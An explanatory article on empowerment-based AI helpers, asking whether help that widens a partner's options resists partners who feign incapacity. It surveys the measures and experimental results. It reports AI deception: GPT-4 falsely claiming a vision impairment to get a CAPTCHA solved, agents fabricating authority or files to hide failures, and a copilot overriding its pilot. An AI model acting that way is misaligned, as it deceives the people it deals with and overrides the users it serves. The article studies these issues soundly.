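# Empowerment-based assistance and feigned incapacity: can help that ignores claimed need be exploited less?

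## What does it mean to help someone without relying on their claimed need?

Empowerment-based assistance is a way of designing helpers to increase what a partner can bring about, whatever the partner's aims are. The helper may be a robot, a program or a language model, and the partner may be a person or another artificial agent. Most other helpers are designed to find out the partner's aim from words or actions and then work towards it. Researchers proposed the empowerment-based method for situations in which aims are hard to guess. It may also be relevant to the older problem that people, and now machines, sometimes lie about how much help they need.

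Feigned incapacity is pretending to be less able than one is in order to get help or avoid work. Popular writing calls the domestic version weaponised incompetence. Suppose one of two flatmates falsely says he cannot work the washing machine, and the other does both loads because that is quicker than arguing. If clean clothes are worth 10 units to the first flatmate and doing the washing takes away 4, he gets 6 by being honest and 10 by pretending. The payoff from feigning is what a partner gets by pretending to be unable minus what it would get by being honest, which here is 4.

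The second flatmate could have taped a card with the right settings to the machine. The pretender would then know how to do his own washing, would still have to do it, and would end up with about 6 whether he lied or not. This is why help that widens options is attractive, but whether it works depends on the lie. A flatmate who claims to have a bad back gets nothing from a card, and the obvious way to widen his options is to carry the basket for him.

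### GPT-4 and the vision impairment

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much-discussed case of an AI feigning incapacity. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, which tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. In one test, the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for the solution. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote, "I should make up an excuse for why I cannot solve CAPTCHAs." It then told the worker that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the answer.

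ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a longer transcript that the testers published later, shows the model giving a false reason for a real need. The prompt told the model that it could not process images or audio and gave it the task of hiring a human. A researcher typed the model's browser commands and intervened once, replacing the model's proposal to hand the puzzle to a copy of itself with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved the first CAPTCHA from a screenshot without asking for an explanation, and asked about robots only when given the second. By the time the model submitted the second solution, the CAPTCHA had timed out.

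So the model gained nothing from the lie, and nobody can tell whether the worker would have refused to help if it had answered honestly. The case also doesn't quite fit the definition of feigned incapacity, because a helper who tested whether the model could read the image would have found that it really couldn't. The model misstated the cause, presumably because a worker might turn down a robot but help a person with poor eyesight. If the model had been able to read the puzzle, the same claim would have been feigned incapacity in the strict sense.

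Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, class the CAPTCHA lie as strategic deception, meaning misleading output that a system selects because it advances an objective. Their taxonomy has a separate category for a model's claims about its own capabilities, whether overstated or understated. Of the 50 existing benchmarks they sorted, 42% concerned claims about the outside world, while claims about capabilities were under-represented, so there is little evidence about them.

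### How AI agents misstate their abilities to each other

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. The researchers had one language-model agent try to influence another in five simulated workplaces. In three of these, the first agent needs the second to approve a data-protection proposal, a piece of code with a security flaw or a draft research report, each with built-in grounds for refusal. The two agents exchange at most eight messages. In one group of runs, the researchers told the first agent to get its way by deception. An automated grader marked every statement that the scenario's documents contradicted. It labelled falsehoods about the world "false assertion" and falsehoods about the speaker's own abilities or access "capability deception".

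Across 10,844 such conversations, false assertions appeared in 77% and capability deception in 10%. Human annotators checked a sample of the grader's false-claim findings and judged 85% of them correct. Instructing agents to deceive raised approval by 31 percentage points, although part of that gain may have come from deceivers being allowed to keep arguing after a refusal, which baseline agents could not do. In a fourth workplace, where two agents negotiated a meeting time as equals, deceivers got their preferred slot in 69.7% of runs, compared with 2.7% at baseline.

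The 10% covers both forms of what Smith and colleagues call capability deception: feigning weakness to avoid scrutiny and exaggerating one's capabilities to deter challenges. They give no separate figures for the two, so the 10% can't be read as a rate of feigned incapacity. In their one printed example, which is an exaggeration, an agent told a reviewer that it was forwarding a binding order from the data protection officer, though it had no such authority. The rate of feigned incapacity could also be higher than 10%, because a statement counted as false only if the documents contradicted it, and documents are unlikely to settle what an agent privately can or cannot do.

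These agents lied because someone told them to. In the baseline runs, agents made false claims of any kind in only 3.5% of conversations. But when the researchers told agents to persuade and expressly forbade fabrication, 57% of conversations still contained a false claim, though some of these may have been honest errors. An agent told to obtain something seems quite likely to misstate facts, even if nobody has asked it to lie.

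Most misstatements documented elsewhere exaggerate ability rather than understate it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 11 language models on tasks that something in the environment blocked. The agents typically concealed the failure by guessing results, substituting other sources or fabricating files. Prompting them not to do this reduced it only a little.

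When a good reputation brings work, agents have an incentive to overstate their ability. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) argues that systems that assign jobs by self-reported quality steer work to whichever agent exaggerates most. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a planning agent that finds a legal summariser in a public directory and gets back a fluent but wrong summary, with no sign that a smaller, cheaper model wrote it. Only the provider knows the summariser's true ability. The same gap in knowledge should favour understatement where apparent weakness brings help or excuses an agent from work, though neither paper tests this.

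The gap is likely to matter more as agents deal with strangers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect organisations' agents to interact increasingly with unknown counterparties, in some settings with no common authority over them. A helper may then have little information beyond what its partner says and does.

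How much a partner gains by misrepresenting itself also depends on how others respond. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) put teams of four language-model agents in a simulated kitchen and secretly instructed one of them to promise tasks and then do something else about 30% of the time. In 48.3% of the messages in which teammates tried to correct the situation, the speaker took over work instead of directing the shirker. Output stayed fairly close to normal. The shirker broke promises and never claimed to be unable to work, but an agent feigning incapacity would want the same response.

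Catching a partner in a lie does not show that it can manage alone, because dishonesty and real need can go together. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, read 2,583 emails between agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and had not been instructed to deceive. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims, and the odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. This is an association in observed data, and the emails were not specifically about ability, but it fits the CAPTCHA case, in which the model lied and needed the help.

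### Guessing the goal or opening the doors

The usual way to help without being told what to do is goal inference: the helper estimates what the partner wants from its words or actions and then helps it get that. In a simple version the helper keeps a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. After seeing the partner take action *a*, it revises the probability of goal *g* by Bayes' rule,

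P(*g* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *g*) × P(*g*),

so a goal gains ground if a partner with that goal would have been likely to act in that way. The assistance game is the formal setting for much of this work. As Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, summarise it, helper and human work together to maximise a common reward whose parameters only the human knows.

A partner who shares the helper's reward has little reason to feign incapacity if the helper's wasted effort lowers that reward. The two flatmates are not playing an assistance game, because each counts only his own chores. Feigning becomes a problem when the helper acts as if the reward were shared but the partner does not.

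The term P(*a* | *g*) depends on ability, because what someone with a given goal would do depends on what they can do. If a visitor walks past a jar on a high shelf, either she does not want it or she cannot reach it. A helper that believes she has a bad shoulder will still consider the second explanation and may fetch the jar. A false claim about ability can therefore change the goal that the helper infers, even if the partner never mentions a goal. Goal inference can also fail when the partner is honest. Du and colleagues note that people may not act as the helper's model assumes, and that the list of candidate goals may omit the true one.

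They illustrate their alternative with a robot that controls several doors. A person wants to go through door C. A robot that relies on goal inference watches the person, wrongly concludes that the goal is B, and opens B. A robot that relies on empowerment makes no guess about the goal and opens both B and C, because each gives the person somewhere new to go. It leaves A shut because the doorway is too small for this person, and D shut because it leads to the same place as C. Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about later states. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Opening more doors raises it only if this person can then reach more places.

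The method also favours help that lets people act for themselves. Du and colleagues describe a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person, or it could clear a path and let the person walk. Their method aims to clear the path. This preserves the independence of an honest partner who can walk. A partner who can walk but would rather not gets less from this helper than from one that carries people on request.

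### Four things a helper may rely on

A decision to help can depend on the partner's goal, ability and observed behaviour, and on how much weight the helper gives the partner relative to others. The first flatmate could try to distort any of these. He could invent a job interview for which he needs a clean shirt, say that he cannot work the machine, fumble with the dial while someone is watching, or insist that his washing matters more than that of a third flatmate who is also waiting. The third flatmate is a bystander, an agent that shares the environment but is not receiving help.

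Goal-agnostic help is chosen without any estimate of what the partner wants. Inventing a goal, such as an interview, therefore no longer works, but the helper still relies on other inputs, as the design used by Du and colleagues shows. In their grid-world simulation, the helper is not given the human's goal or way of choosing actions, but it assumes that the human can step into any free neighbouring square. Where human and robot share a workspace, the helper learns what the human can do by observing them. A coefficient sets how much the human's empowerment counts against the robot's other duties, such as avoiding collisions. Their set-up needs no weights between people because it has only one human, but a household or a team would need them.

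Suppose the corridor also has a door E with an ordinary handle, which the person can turn without help, and E is the only way into the room behind it. Opening E adds nothing to what the person can reach, so the robot leaves it alone. If the person pretends to be unable to turn handles and the robot believes it, the robot stops counting that room as reachable, and opening E appears to make it reachable again. The robot then opens E, doing a job the person could have done, even though it never asked where the person wants to go.

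A helper that doesn't rely on its partner's stated goals can therefore still rely on how capable the partner appears. Whether feigning incapacity still benefits the partner depends on how the helper estimates the partner's ability and what the partner must give up to distort that estimate.

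## How does a helper measure another agent's options, and what must it know?

The simplest estimate of a partner's ability is the number of places it can reach. Empowerment expresses this number in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a person stands in a hall with four open doors, each leading to a different room, the four rooms give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because two such questions are enough to find out which room the person chose. Eight rooms would give 3 bits.

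Because empowerment is logarithmic, opening a door adds more of it when a person has fewer rooms to go to. A second room adds one bit for a person who has one, while a ninth adds about 0.17 bits for a person who has eight. A helper that maximises empowerment therefore has more reason to open the same door for someone who seems confined, so a partner may benefit from seeming confined.

Counting does not work when the same action can lead to different results. The full definition covers that case and also shows which facts about the partner a helper must obtain.

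### Mutual information and channel capacity

Let *A* be what the person does and *S* the state in which the person ends up. Entropy measures the uncertainty about *S* in bits:

H(*S*) = −Σ p(*s*) log₂ p(*s*).

Mutual information is the amount by which that uncertainty falls, on average, once somebody learns what the person did:

I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*).

If the person picks one of the four doors at random, and every door leads reliably to its own room, H(*S*) is 2 bits. Knowing the door removes all uncertainty about the room, so the mutual information is also 2 bits. If the person goes to the kitchen every time, there is no uncertainty to remove and the mutual information is zero, even though the other three doors are still open.

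Channel capacity takes habit out of the calculation. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

C = max over p(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*).

Engineers use channel capacity to describe how much information a noisy telephone line can carry. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats an agent's body and surroundings as the line. The input is a sequence of *n* actions, and the output is whatever the agent's sensors register *n* steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that line. The person in the hall has 2 bits of empowerment even if they only ever visit the kitchen.

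Noise in the results of actions lowers empowerment. A lift with two buttons gives its passenger 1 bit if it always goes to the right floor, but only 0.53 bits if it goes to the wrong one a tenth of the time. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach. With noise, the standard way to calculate it is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a guess at how often to take each action, raises the probability of actions whose results stand out from the average result, and repeats until the estimate stops rising. To use it, the helper must know the probability of every outcome of every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. Five possible moves give 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten.

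The designer also has to choose *n*. With *n* = 3, a room four steps away doesn't count. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) makes the related complaint that empowerment leaves out important non-local facts about an agent's control over its environment.

In the original definition of empowerment, an action counts only if the agent can perceive its result. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of someone in a completely dark room, who can't see the effect of anything they do. A helper using this definition would need to know how well its partner sees and hears, so a false claim of poor eyesight could distort its estimate of the partner's options as much as a false claim of weak arms. The assistance methods described below mostly count states of the world instead.

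A partner's empowerment also depends on what the partner knows. Suppose someone randomly rewires the two lift buttons every morning. A passenger who knows today's arrangement has 1 bit of empowerment, while one who doesn't has no control over the floor and so has zero bits. Salge and colleagues show that, in general, knowing more about the state of the world never lowers empowerment and can raise it. So a card of settings taped to a washing machine can count as help. But the helper has to know whether the partner already knew the settings, which the partner is in the best position to lie about.

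The helper also needs to know what each action *causes*. If a person takes an umbrella whenever rain is forecast, umbrellas will be correlated with wet streets without causing them. Salge and colleagues therefore define the channel by what happens when someone sets the action deliberately, independently of other influences. A helper usually can't force its partner to try every action, so it needs a model of what would happen if the partner did.

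### Simulating what the partner could do

Du and colleagues supply that model in the form of a simulator. Their helper learns by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error aimed at a high total reward over time, and they build the partner's options into the reward:

reward = original reward + *c* × human empowerment.

The coefficient *c* weighs the person's empowerment against the helper's other duties. In the grid world with movable blocks, the helper simulates 1,000 trajectories from the current position and takes the logarithm of the number of distinct final states of the person and the blocks. Because the state includes the blocks' positions, this measure is a little broader than a count of the squares the person can stand on.

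Counting end states doesn't work in a continuous space, because no two simulated runs end in exactly the same place. Du and colleagues faced this problem in their version of the video game *Lunar Lander*, in which a human pilot and a software copilot steer the same spacecraft. Instead of counting, their program simulates ten trajectories of random actions from the current state and computes the variance of the craft's final positions. The copilot gets a larger bonus when the variance is higher. Computing the variance takes a fraction of the computation needed to calculate capacity, so the copilot can learn while a person is playing.

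Variance is a rough substitute for empowerment. If a person in a corridor can reach two spots 10 metres apart, and simulated runs end equally often at each, the variance is 25 square metres. If the person can also reach a spot halfway between them, and runs end equally often at all three, the variance falls to about 16.7, but empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.58. A helper that maximised variance would therefore keep the middle spot blocked.

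Variance also doesn't distinguish control from chance. Someone sliding on ice could end up in many different places but has very little control over which one. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that noise is small compared with the effect of actions, and about equal in every state. If one part of a building were icier than the rest, their measure would tend to be higher there.

The partner's real habits do not affect the estimate, because the simulated moves are random. A person who never goes upstairs still gets credit for the upstairs rooms if the simulator lets that person climb stairs. Information about ability comes only from the list of moves that the simulator allows. The grid-world helper has a fixed list that the person's behavior cannot change, but a helper that builds the list by watching its partner is easier to mislead.

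In *Lunar Lander*, the human and the copilot act on the same craft, so the variance reflects how controllable the craft is for the two together, and the calculation can't separate the human's share.

### Watching what the partner does

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) replaces empowerment with choice so that the helper needs neither a simulator nor a list of its partner's actions. The helper estimates choice from the states it sees its partner pass through, and the paper proposes three versions of this measure.

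Discrete choice is the number of states the partner could be in after *n* steps, given how it actually behaves. Entropic choice is the entropy of the probability distribution over those states, so likely destinations count for more than rare ones. Immediate choice is the entropy of the partner's next action. It equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads to a different state.

Suppose the person in the hall goes to the kitchen 70% of the time and to each of the other three rooms 10% of the time. Discrete choice is 4, or 2 bits on a log scale. Entropic choice is 1.36 bits, and so is immediate choice, since each door leads to a different room. If the person starts going to the kitchen every time, discrete choice drops to 1 and the other two drop to zero. Empowerment is 2 bits in both cases, because the person can still reach all four rooms.

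To compute the first two, the helper keeps a table of how often each state has followed each other state while the helper itself stood in a given place. It turns these tallies into probabilities and applies the table *n* times to the partner's current state, which gives the probabilities of where the partner will be *n* steps later. It then counts the states with a probability above zero, or computes the entropy. The procedure assumes that the helper stays put for those *n* steps. For entropic choice the formula is

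choice = H(state after *n* steps | the helper's own actions),

and the condition after the bar is there because the helper is part of the state. Without it, a helper could raise its score by wandering about at random.

In larger environments the tables become unmanageable. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose training a neural network to predict the partner's next action and taking the entropy of its predictions. In their two larger games, though, they instead read the action probabilities directly from the partner's own program, which a helper that had just met its partner could not do.

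Under immediate choice, someone who knows exactly which door they want scores lower than someone who is undecided, even if both could open every door. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the partner acts noisily, choosing better actions more often but not always. A partner that always took its single best action would score zero in every state, so the helper could not use the scores to choose between states.

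Entropic choice, like variance, counts outcomes the person doesn't control. If the person presses "kitchen" every time but a faulty wheelchair takes them to one of the four rooms at random, entropic choice is 2 bits. The mutual information between what they press and where they end up is zero, which better describes their situation.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use that mutual information. Effective empowerment is the information that the partner's action carries about a later state, when both partner and helper behave as they really do:

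I(partner's action now; later state | current state),

which they then add up over time, giving less weight to later moments. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far: with γ = 0.9 the average is about ten steps. In a world without noise, and one step ahead, effective empowerment equals entropic choice, so the person who favours the kitchen 70% of the time has 1.36 bits of it.

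Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the original quantity potential empowerment to distinguish it from effective empowerment. A hiker maximising potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where all the trails start, and stays there, while one maximising effective empowerment walks down different trails. Potential empowerment at a given spot is the highest effective empowerment that any behaviour starting there could achieve.

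A designer worried about feigned incapacity would probably prefer potential empowerment, since a partner can't lower it just by leaving options unused, but it is hard to compute. Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximises it at scale in high-dimensional, continuous settings, whereas there are many for effective empowerment. Myers and colleagues attribute the difficulty in their own case to the helper having samples only of how its partner behaves now, and none of how a more capable version of the partner would behave.

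### Estimating effective empowerment without a simulator

Myers and colleagues propose a method called Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). A network gets a batch of recorded moments and a shuffled batch of later states, and must match each later state to the moment it belongs to. It does this once with the partner's action included and once without. If including the action makes the matching much easier, the action must have had something to do with what came later.

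In more detail, the program learns three functions that each turn their inputs into a list of numbers:

- φ(*s*, *a*ᴿ, *a*ᴴ), from the current state, the helper's action and the partner's action
- φ′(*s*, *a*ᴿ), from the current state and the helper's action only
- ψ(*g*), from a later state *g*.

Training raises the inner product of φ and ψ (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up) when the later state really did follow, and lowers it for the other states in the batch. The same goes for φ′ and ψ. Machine-learning researchers call this contrastive learning. Once training has converged, the difference between the two inner products is, up to a constant,

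log [ P(*g* | *s*, *a*ᴿ, *a*ᴴ) / P(*g* | *s*, *a*ᴿ) ].

If turning left makes a person four times as likely to be in the kitchen later, the log ratio for the kitchen is 2 bits. The average log ratio over everything that happens is the mutual information in the definition. The constant doesn't matter because it is the same whatever the helper does.

The helper's reward is the difference (φ − φ′)·ψ(*g*). The program runs an episode with the partner, stores it, updates the three functions and then the helper's behaviour by reinforcement learning, and repeats. Nobody has to write down the rules of the environment or the partner's goals.

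The helper must be able to observe its partner's actions, which Myers and colleagues name as one of the main limitations. A camera can show that a person has moved without showing which control they pressed. The helper also has to learn by trial and error with its partner, so its early help may be poor. The method assumes that helper and partner see the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that a helper that can restrict what it observes might increase its reward by doing that instead of helping.

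### What extra bits are worth to the partner

None of these measures refers to what the partner wants, so there has to be some argument that more bits are good for the partner. Myers and colleagues prove one for effective empowerment. Write *E* for effective empowerment and *J* for the partner's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their theorem is

√*E* ≤ (β/e) × *J*,

where e is about 2.718 and β measures how consistently the partner picks good actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the best one. Turned round, the theorem puts a floor of (e/β)√*E* under the average reward. Quadrupling the empowerment doubles the floor. The reward itself need not double, and it could even fall if it started well above the floor.

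The proof uses the partner's goal to link present actions to distant states. The direct effect of one step to the left fades with time. Far enough into the future, the step is informative about where the person will be only because it is evidence of their goal, which will drive all their later steps. Actions therefore can't carry more information about distant states than they carry about the goal. A noisily rational person's actions carry much information about the goal only if some actions serve it considerably better than others, which requires a fair amount of reward to be within reach. So in the long-horizon case that the theorem covers, effective empowerment is high only if the partner's behaviour reveals its goals, although the helper never estimates them.

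The theorem holds for γ close to 1. One of its two assumptions about the world is that, before the partner does anything, every state is equally likely to be the goal. A real person is much more likely to want the kitchen than the boiler cupboard. Myers and colleagues say that the argument can work for other distributions of goals, but that the helper would generally need a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want. The helper would then need some of the knowledge about goals that the method was supposed to do without, though it takes less to know what people in general want than what this person wants now. *J* is also an average over all possible goals, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything for a particular partner with a particular goal.

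The other assumption is that the partner can reach every state with some probability, under some combination of its own and the helper's behaviour. The proof uses this to make long-run behaviour independent of the starting point, so in practice the assumption rules out important changes that can't be undone. A simulation that keeps resetting to random positions meets this condition automatically, but a real setting where plates can break or someone can miss the only train does not.

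Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for potential empowerment. In worlds with finitely many states, where the reward is unknown and its distribution favours no direction, a state's potential empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt once it learns the reward. They also show that if the distribution does favour some directions, a highly empowered state may offer no such benefit. For example, a person with eight unlocked store cupboards and a locked garden gate has 3 bits of empowerment, but these are useless if the person only ever wants to get into the garden.

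In continuous worlds the link can fail even when rewards vary smoothly. Someone who can set a cup down at any of a thousand distinguishable points within one millimetre has nearly 10 bits of control over the cup, but hardly anyone would care which point they chose. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still offer arbitrarily little useful adaptation. This is a particular problem for robots, which work with continuous positions.

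### Counting the goals a fallible partner can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, include goals explicitly but avoid guessing which one the person has. Their measure is ICCEA power, short for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. For each goal on a list of those a person might have, the helper estimates how likely the person would be to achieve it, given what they know and how well they choose.

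A goal here is a set of states, such as "the person is in the garden at noon". For each goal, the calculation is as follows.

1. The helper works out how good each action would look to the person. The person has fixed beliefs about how other people behave, and expects the helper to do the worst thing that its commitments still allow.
2. It predicts what the person would do. With some probability they follow a habit, and otherwise they choose an action with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β is the same kind of rationality parameter as in the ESR theorem.
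3. It computes the probability *V*(*g*) that the person would achieve goal *g* by behaving like this, given what the helper actually plans to do.

The person's power in bits is then

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ,

with the sum running over all the goals on the list. If the person can choose freely among four rooms and reach any of them for certain, *W* is 2 bits, the same as empowerment.

The exponent ζ (zeta) expresses a preference for reliability. Heitzig and Potham want it above 1 and use 2 in their simulation. With ζ = 2, four rooms that the person reaches only 90% of the time give 1.70 bits. They also compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own. With ζ = 2, the first person has 1 bit and the second has 0. This objective therefore gives a helper a reason to make outcomes reliable as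 well as to make them possible.

Heitzig and Potham make the first step pessimistic to give the robot a reason to commit itself. They don't claim that people really expect the worst from a robot. Suppose a robot can do either of two jobs. If it offers the person two labelled buttons and binds itself to the labels, a careful person gets whichever job they want and has 1 bit of power. If the robot just picks a job and does it, the person has 0 bits. If the buttons work but have no labels, the person can only guess, and with ζ = 2 their power is −1 bit, which is worse than having no buttons.

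The rationality parameter also limits how many options are worth offering. Suppose the helper can set out *k* options, each of which is certain to achieve a different goal. The chance that the person picks the one they want is e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1), which falls as *k* grows. More options add to the number of goals but make each one less certain. Putting the chance into the formula for *W* and setting the slope to zero gives

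*k* ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With ζ = 2, the best menu has about 2 options for β = 1, 6 for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3. These menus are long. At β = 3 the person gets what they wanted only 53% of the time, and most designers of ticket machines would want a higher success rate. A higher ζ shortens the menu.

Under the formula, a partner who seems muddled also loses options. If their β appears to have dropped from 3 to 1, their menu would shrink from 19 options to 2. This does not happen with ordinary empowerment, which assumes a perfectly rational agent and always favours more options. Heitzig and Potham show that, for a single decision, empowerment never exceeds *W* if each outcome counts as a goal, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational.

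Apparent mistakes also affect how often the robot should ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if a person is fairly patient and presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the robot should ask twice before acting. With a small discount for the delay, this raises the person's chance of getting what they want from 90% to nearly 99%. Someone who was only pretending to press wrong buttons would find the questions a nuisance.

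The helper needs a world model that predicts the results of every combination of actions, a list of possible goals broad enough that every outcome fulfils at least one, and figures for the person's habits, beliefs and rationality. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a helper might estimate β from observation, in which case the partner can influence the estimate by behaving differently. They also worry that training could unintentionally produce a world model with "convenient" but wrong figures for human behaviour, and that a helper using it would believe it was empowering people when it wasn't. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

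### What each measure takes as input

In the table below, "no" means the calculation doesn't use the input directly. A designer can still use the input indirectly, for instance by inferring from a partner's behaviour which actions the partner can take.

| Measure | Partner's action set | Simulator | Partner's actual behaviour | Model of its rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (Klyubin and colleagues) | Yes, and what the partner can perceive | Yes, or the probability of every outcome of every action sequence | No | No; assumes the partner could use any action |
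| Count or variance of simulated end states (Du and colleagues) | Yes; assumed in advance or learned by watching | Yes | No; simulated moves are random | No |
| Discrete and entropic choice (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | No | No; the helper tallies observed changes of state | Yes | No figure needed, but assumes noisy choices |
| Immediate choice (Franzmeyer and colleagues) | No, but assumes that each action leads to a different state | No | Yes; the probabilities of its next action | No figure needed, but assumes noisy choices |
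| Effective empowerment, estimated by ESR (Myers and colleagues) | No full list, but the helper must see each action taken | No; the helper learns by trial and error with the partner | Yes | Not for the estimate; the reward theorem assumes noisy rationality |
| ICCEA power, for one person (Heitzig and Potham) | Yes | Yes; a world model | No, unless the helper estimates β or habits from it | Yes; β, habits and beliefs about others |

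## Does increasing options help an honest partner?

A partner who is really stuck can gain a lot from a helper that maximises empowerment. Du and colleagues tested this in their grid world, where some blocks are too heavy for the simulated person to move. In one layout, four blocks trap the person at the centre of the grid, and in another, two blocks trap them in a corner. The person heads straight for a goal that the helper can't see, and the helper can move any block into a free neighbouring square. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

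They compared this helper with one that inferred the goal from a list of either two candidates or every square in the grid. In some runs, they left the true goal off the list. The last row of the table shows a helper that knew the goal. Step counts are averages over successful trials only.

| Helper | Centre: success | Centre: steps | Corner: success | Corner: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal listed | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
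| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.30 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.80 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Variance substitute for empowerment | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Helper that knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.10 |

Goal inference worked best when the list was short and correct. It failed when the helper was unsure or mistaken and moved a block onto the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, and because standing still gave no new evidence about their goal, the helper never corrected itself. The empowerment helper has no list that could be wrong, but it took nearly twice as long in the centre layout because it used moves to open routes the person didn't need.

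Whether those extra steps are worthwhile depends on how many steps a failure wastes. In the centre layout, if a failure wastes all 1,000 steps, the empowerment helper is faster on average once the probability that the two-candidate list omits the true goal exceeds about 0.5%. If somebody notices the problem and fixes it after 20 steps, that probability would have to exceed about 27%. So a helper that people can easily correct has much less reason to avoid guessing.

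### A copilot that hovers

Du and colleagues also ran a study in which twenty people played *Lunar Lander* with two copilots. Both copilots earned a reward for landing at the right site, but neither could see the site, and each had only the player's last 20 inputs as a guide to where it was. One copilot also received the bonus for variance in the craft's simulated final positions. The study therefore shows what a bonus for options adds to an ordinary copilot, not how empowerment performs on its own or against explicit goal inference.

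After 25 practice games, each participant played 50 games with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. Du and colleagues varied the order so that practice would not favour either one. Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the other. They also rated the other copilot higher for making parts of the task easier, at 6.4 out of 7 against 5.55.

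The survey provides weaker evidence that players felt more in control. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest this may be because the copilot with the bonus steadied and slowed the craft but took away some of their control over the left and right thrusters. Most players still benefited from this help and landed more often.

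The result also depended on giving the bonus a small weight in the copilot's reward. Du and colleagues chose 0.001 after testing values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots. Larger weights made the copilot focus more on stability. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, so the craft never landed.

Du and colleagues attribute the hovering to too much emphasis on stability. There is probably also a more basic reason, which is that the bonus rewards having options and landing removes them all. A craft in the air can still end up in many places, but once it lands, as the player wants, it stays where it is and the game is over.

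### Doors, apples and a dead end

A helper can also hinder its partner by standing in the wrong place. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their choice-maximising helper in two small grids. In the first, the partner wanted an apple behind a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In the second, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. The partner could fetch that apple alone if the helper stayed out of the way.

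The results depended on the helper's horizon and discount factor. The horizon is how many steps ahead the helper looks when measuring the partner's choice, and the discount factor is how much the helper values the partner's later choice compared with its present choice. When the discount factor was high, a helper with a long horizon held the door open and stayed clear of the passage, while a helper with a short horizon stood at the entrance to the passage and kept the partner out.

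The helper blocks the passage because of how the measure counts options. Someone in a narrow passage can reach very few squares within one to three steps, so a count over that horizon makes the passage look bad for the partner. A helper that also gives weight to the partner's future then has a reason to keep the partner out. Over 12 steps, an effectively unlimited horizon in a grid this small, the partner can walk in and out again. The passage then no longer looks bad, and blocking it only reduces the number of squares the partner can reach.

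Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method in the same grids at horizons from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 steps and left the passage clear only at 1 and 2, so 2 was the only horizon that worked in both grids. A designer who hadn't already seen the layouts couldn't have known that. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's estimate mixes the helper's own options with the partner's.

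Franzmeyer and colleagues then tested larger games. In the foraging game, two agents can collect an apple only by standing on different sides of it at the same time. They took a partner that had already learned to cooperate, froze its behaviour and trained a new helper to maximise the partner's immediate choice. The partner earned about as much reward as it did with a helper trained directly on that reward, and far more than with a helper that moved at random.

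In the tag game, three pursuers chased the partner while three helpers tried to protect it. Pursuers caught the partner less often when the helpers maximised its choice than when they learned from the partner's own reward, even though that reward is what matters. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that choice was easier to learn from because the number of escape routes changes constantly, whereas a reward for avoiding capture gives no information until somebody is caught.

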